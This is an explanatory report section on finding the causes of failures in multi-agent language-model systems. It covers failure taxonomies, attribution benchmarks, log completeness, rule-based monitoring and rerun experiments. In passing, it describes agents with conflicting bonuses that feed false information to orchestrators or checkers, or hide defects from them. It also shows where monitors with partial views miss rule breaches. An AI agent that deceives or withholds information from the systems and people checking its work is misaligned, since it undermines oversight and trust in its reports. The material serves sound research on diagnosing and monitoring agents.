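A checker that catches every such mistake is worthless if it also stops a fifth of the good orders, even if it costs nothing to run. One that catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly stops 5% of the good orders is worth about 0.70 per order before subtracting its cost. False alarms matter more than missed mistakes here because good orders are common and profitable. The balance would be different for a payment that can't be reversed.

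None of these arrangements removes a conflict of goals. A stock agent with a bonus for every release can give false information to an orchestrator, a database or a checker that relies on its reports, just as it could to a peer.

The hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with messages between workers, took the most turns of any arrangement and were slightly less successful on average than a single agent. Misread messages and clashing assignments made up 12.4% of their errors or affected runs, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone. A designer who starts with one agent and adds a part only to fix a failure that has occurred can at least see whether each addition helped.

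## How can the cause of a coordination failure be found?

Suppose a customer orders lamp 17, and the agent that reads the order writes down 71. The stock agent reserves lamp 71, the payment agent charges for it, and the delivery agent ships it. Nothing looks wrong until the customer opens the parcel. The delivery agent was the last to act before the error was noticed, but it acted sensibly on its local view, as did the stock and payment agents.

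An investigator could find the mistake by comparing the order with the first agent's note, if somebody kept both. When a process crosses several companies, there may be no log of everything the agents read. There may also be no alert to prompt an investigation. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an explicit error signal.

### Classifying failures

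The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts failures by type. They collected traces, or records of runs, from seven popular systems working on more than 200 tasks. With six expert annotators, they refined the definitions by repeatedly checking how well annotators agreed. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also built a language-model judge to label more traces, and the public dataset now has 1,642.

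MAST has fourteen types of failure in three categories:

- **Specification.** An agent disobeys the task's requirements, steps outside its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts away from the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning.
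- **Verification.** The agents stop too early, check the result incompletely or not at all, or check it incorrectly.

These labels describe what happened, but failures with the same label can have different causes. For example, a stock agent might withhold information about a scratch because it has a conflicting goal, such as keeping write-offs low, or because it doesn't realise anyone else needs to know.

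In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn 242 traces labelled as misalignment into questions about what one agent should have understood about another. Only 39 were clear cases. In another 21, they couldn't isolate a single explanation. For example, a programming agent ignored a request for a command-line program and built a graphical one, possibly because of a setting in the software.

Some problems found in failed runs also occur in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Finding incorrect verification in a failed run therefore doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

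MAST also came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST failure types, such as losing the conversation history, assume a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Other failures, such as no agent discovering that a teammate has a useful ability, have no counterpart in MAST.

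### Naming the agent and the step

Automatic failure attribution tries to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose another agent in the lamp shop checks each parcel against the order and misses the wrong lamp. The agent that wrote down 71 is responsible under the first definition, but the checker is responsible under the second, because the shop could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both answers are useful, but they lead to different repairs.

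For the Who&When dataset, Zhang and colleagues asked three experts to label 184 failures from 127 systems. The labeling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators all chose the same point in the trace 73.9% of the time. An automatic method's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the official label.

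GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named the agent at fault in 53.5% of the Who&When failures when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guesses. It was best at naming the step at fault when it read the log one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

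The Who&When benchmark records what agents wrote, but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from these logs. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete inputs and outputs, and tested a method that reran the system from suspected steps.

Other researchers trained special-purpose programs on labelled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network that models how steps and agents affect each other. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler program that compares the words and fragments of words in each step. The table shows how often these methods were right.

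| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, outputs only | Language model that searches the trace | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | The same | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues' network | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When Pro, deliberately inserted errors | Duan and colleagues' program | | 90.9% |
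| TraceElephant | Duan and colleagues' program | | 27.1% |
| CatchBench, natural failures | Duan and colleagues' program | | 37.5% |

The best results come from errors that researchers inserted, and results on natural failures are much lower. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors, so it may partly recognise the form of an inserted error without understanding the mistake. On systems it hadn't trained on, it found 49.0% of them, slightly fewer than the 49.4% found by always blaming the last step.

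Its 27.1% on TraceElephant is also not clearly better than the results of Chen and colleagues' method, which scored 30.3% when the model had the correct answer to the original task and 26.1% when it didn't.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and specialised workers, Chen and colleagues' method located 52% of the errors made in the last third of a run but only 8% of those made in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later.

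These tools can still narrow a search. On CatchBench, the correct step was among the program's top three suggestions 77.8% of the time. Results combined over many failures are also more reliable than the result for a single failure. In the Magentic-One logs that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though they were wrong about many individual failures.

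### What the log has to contain

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a log matter. They used small workflows in which one component chooses a valid but wrong record and later components process it correctly, much like the order for lamp 71. With complete logs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the original mistake 97.2% of the time, compared with 33.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

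The researchers then reduced the logs to basic fields such as event types, tool names and whether each step had finished. All five models still detected nearly every failure but identified the origin at most 0.5% of the time. In another test, removing only the record of which reference the component had chosen reduced accuracy to zero. The models usually picked the step that first used the wrong reference as the origin. A shop that logs only "order read, lamp reserved, card charged" would have the same problem.

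But complete logs are not always enough. On natural failures from TraceElephant, the same five models found the right step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time, although they received shortened records.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of failures with different origins but identical visible logs. The correct answer, which the instructions allowed, was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. When the models were instructed to rule out other explanations first, the rates fell to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but the other two models didn't improve. A confident diagnosis from a language model is therefore weak evidence unless the log contains enough information to distinguish the possible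 causes.

### Responsibility under agreed rules

An organisation can avoid some arguments about blame by deciding in advance what each agent may do. De Giacomo and colleagues call their version of this guardrailing. The organisation gives agent i a set of permitted strategies, Σᵢ. A monitor then checks the history h, which is everything that has happened so far. The history complies if

h ∈ Pref(CNSᵢ(Σᵢ))

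Here CNSᵢ(Σᵢ) contains every complete run that could happen if agent i followed one of its permitted strategies, whatever the other agents did. Pref contains the beginnings of those runs. Agent i becomes responsible when it first makes a move that leaves the history inconsistent with all of its permitted strategies.

In the travel-expense process, suppose the expense handler's permitted strategies all approve well-documented claims, and reject or return poorly documented ones. Consider this history:

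1. The traveller submits a claim with good documents.
2. The traveller marks the trip as customer-facing, which sends the claim to the handler.
3. The handler rejects the claim.

Every strategy the handler was permitted to use is consistent with the first two moves, but none is consistent with the third, because all of them would have approved the claim. The handler is therefore responsible at the third move. The traveller also failed to get approval, but broke no rule.

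Now suppose the monitor can't see the documents' quality. It sees a customer-facing claim and a rejection, which is what a permitted strategy would produce if the documents were poor. A monitor that never raises an alarm misses the breach, while one that raises an alarm at every rejection also flags handlers who correctly reject claims with poor documents. Better analysis wouldn't help, because the monitor observes the same thing in both cases.

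The company might still learn from totals that some rejections broke the rule. If an audit finds that 20 of 100 customer-facing claims had poor documents, and the handler rejected 30, at least 10 rejections broke the rule, but the monitor can't tell which ones.

A partial view on the handler's side causes the opposite error. Suppose the traveller submitted good documents, but the upload system lost an attachment, so the handler saw poor ones. A monitor with the full history would blame the handler for the rejection, because the theory assumes that every agent sees that history too. A fair rule would have to use only the handler's local view. It would then permit the rejection, and the investigation would move on to the upload system. To apply such a rule, the log must record what each agent received as well as what happened.

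Guardrailing also can't detect a badly chosen goal. For example, the manager's goal allows poorly documented claims to be approved. When a loss occurs and nobody has broken a rule, the rules need checking.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why agents failed, an investigator usually has to change something and rerun the process. The experiments on language-model agents suggest four changes, which a shop could try on copies of failed orders without charging real customers.

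| Change | If results improve | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Give one agent the whole task and all the information | Dividing the work contributed to the failure | The task may be too hard for the model |
| Have software send every request, or answer every request truthfully | Agents weren't asking for information, or weren't providing it | The problem may lie in how agents use what they receive |
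| Restore a dropped requirement to the next agent's instructions | A handoff lost or weakened the requirement | The agent may be ignoring it, or have a reason to |
| Reward every agent for the result of the whole process | An individual goal conflicted with the process-level goal | The agents may be poorly coordinated despite sharing a goal |

The first change is a good starting point because it separates coordination from the difficulty of the task. But it is broader than the other three. It removes partial views, handoffs and separate goals all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

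Automating one side of an exchange shows which side is failing, as long as the software doesn't create a new problem. Yadav and colleagues' automated requests may have created one for o3-mini. Sending only the few requests that matter would be a cleaner test.

Before restoring a requirement, the investigator should check whether the agent already had it. If the agent had the requirement and repeating it just before the decision helps, the agent was failing to use information it had received. The wording of the note also matters. Sun and colleagues found that agents often ignored a restored condition until the note explicitly told them to stop.

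The test of rewards should leave every agent's information unchanged. It should also state the process-level goal in the same words in both versions, because agents may infer something about what the designer wants from a new reward.

Language models can produce different results from the same input, so the investigator also has to rerun the original version. If it succeeds in 40% of reruns, one success after a change is weak evidence that the change fixed the failure. Twenty runs of each version would usually be enough to distinguish success rates of 40% and 80%, but not 40% and 50%.

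More than one change may prevent a coordination failure. When the stock agent hides a scratch to keep write-offs low, the shop might prevent the bad sale by having software send the full inspection record to the payment agent, or by no longer scoring the stock agent on write-offs.

Causes can also interact, so fixing two together can have a different effect from the sum of fixing each alone. In the order example with a bonus for every release, sharing both signals adds 0.96 per order, and replacing the bonus with a shared reward adds 1.12. Doing both adds 2.4, which is more than the sum of 2.08. The warehouse agent makes full use of the payment signal only when it no longer earns a bonus for ignoring it. An investigator who tried each change alone would therefore underestimate their combined effect.
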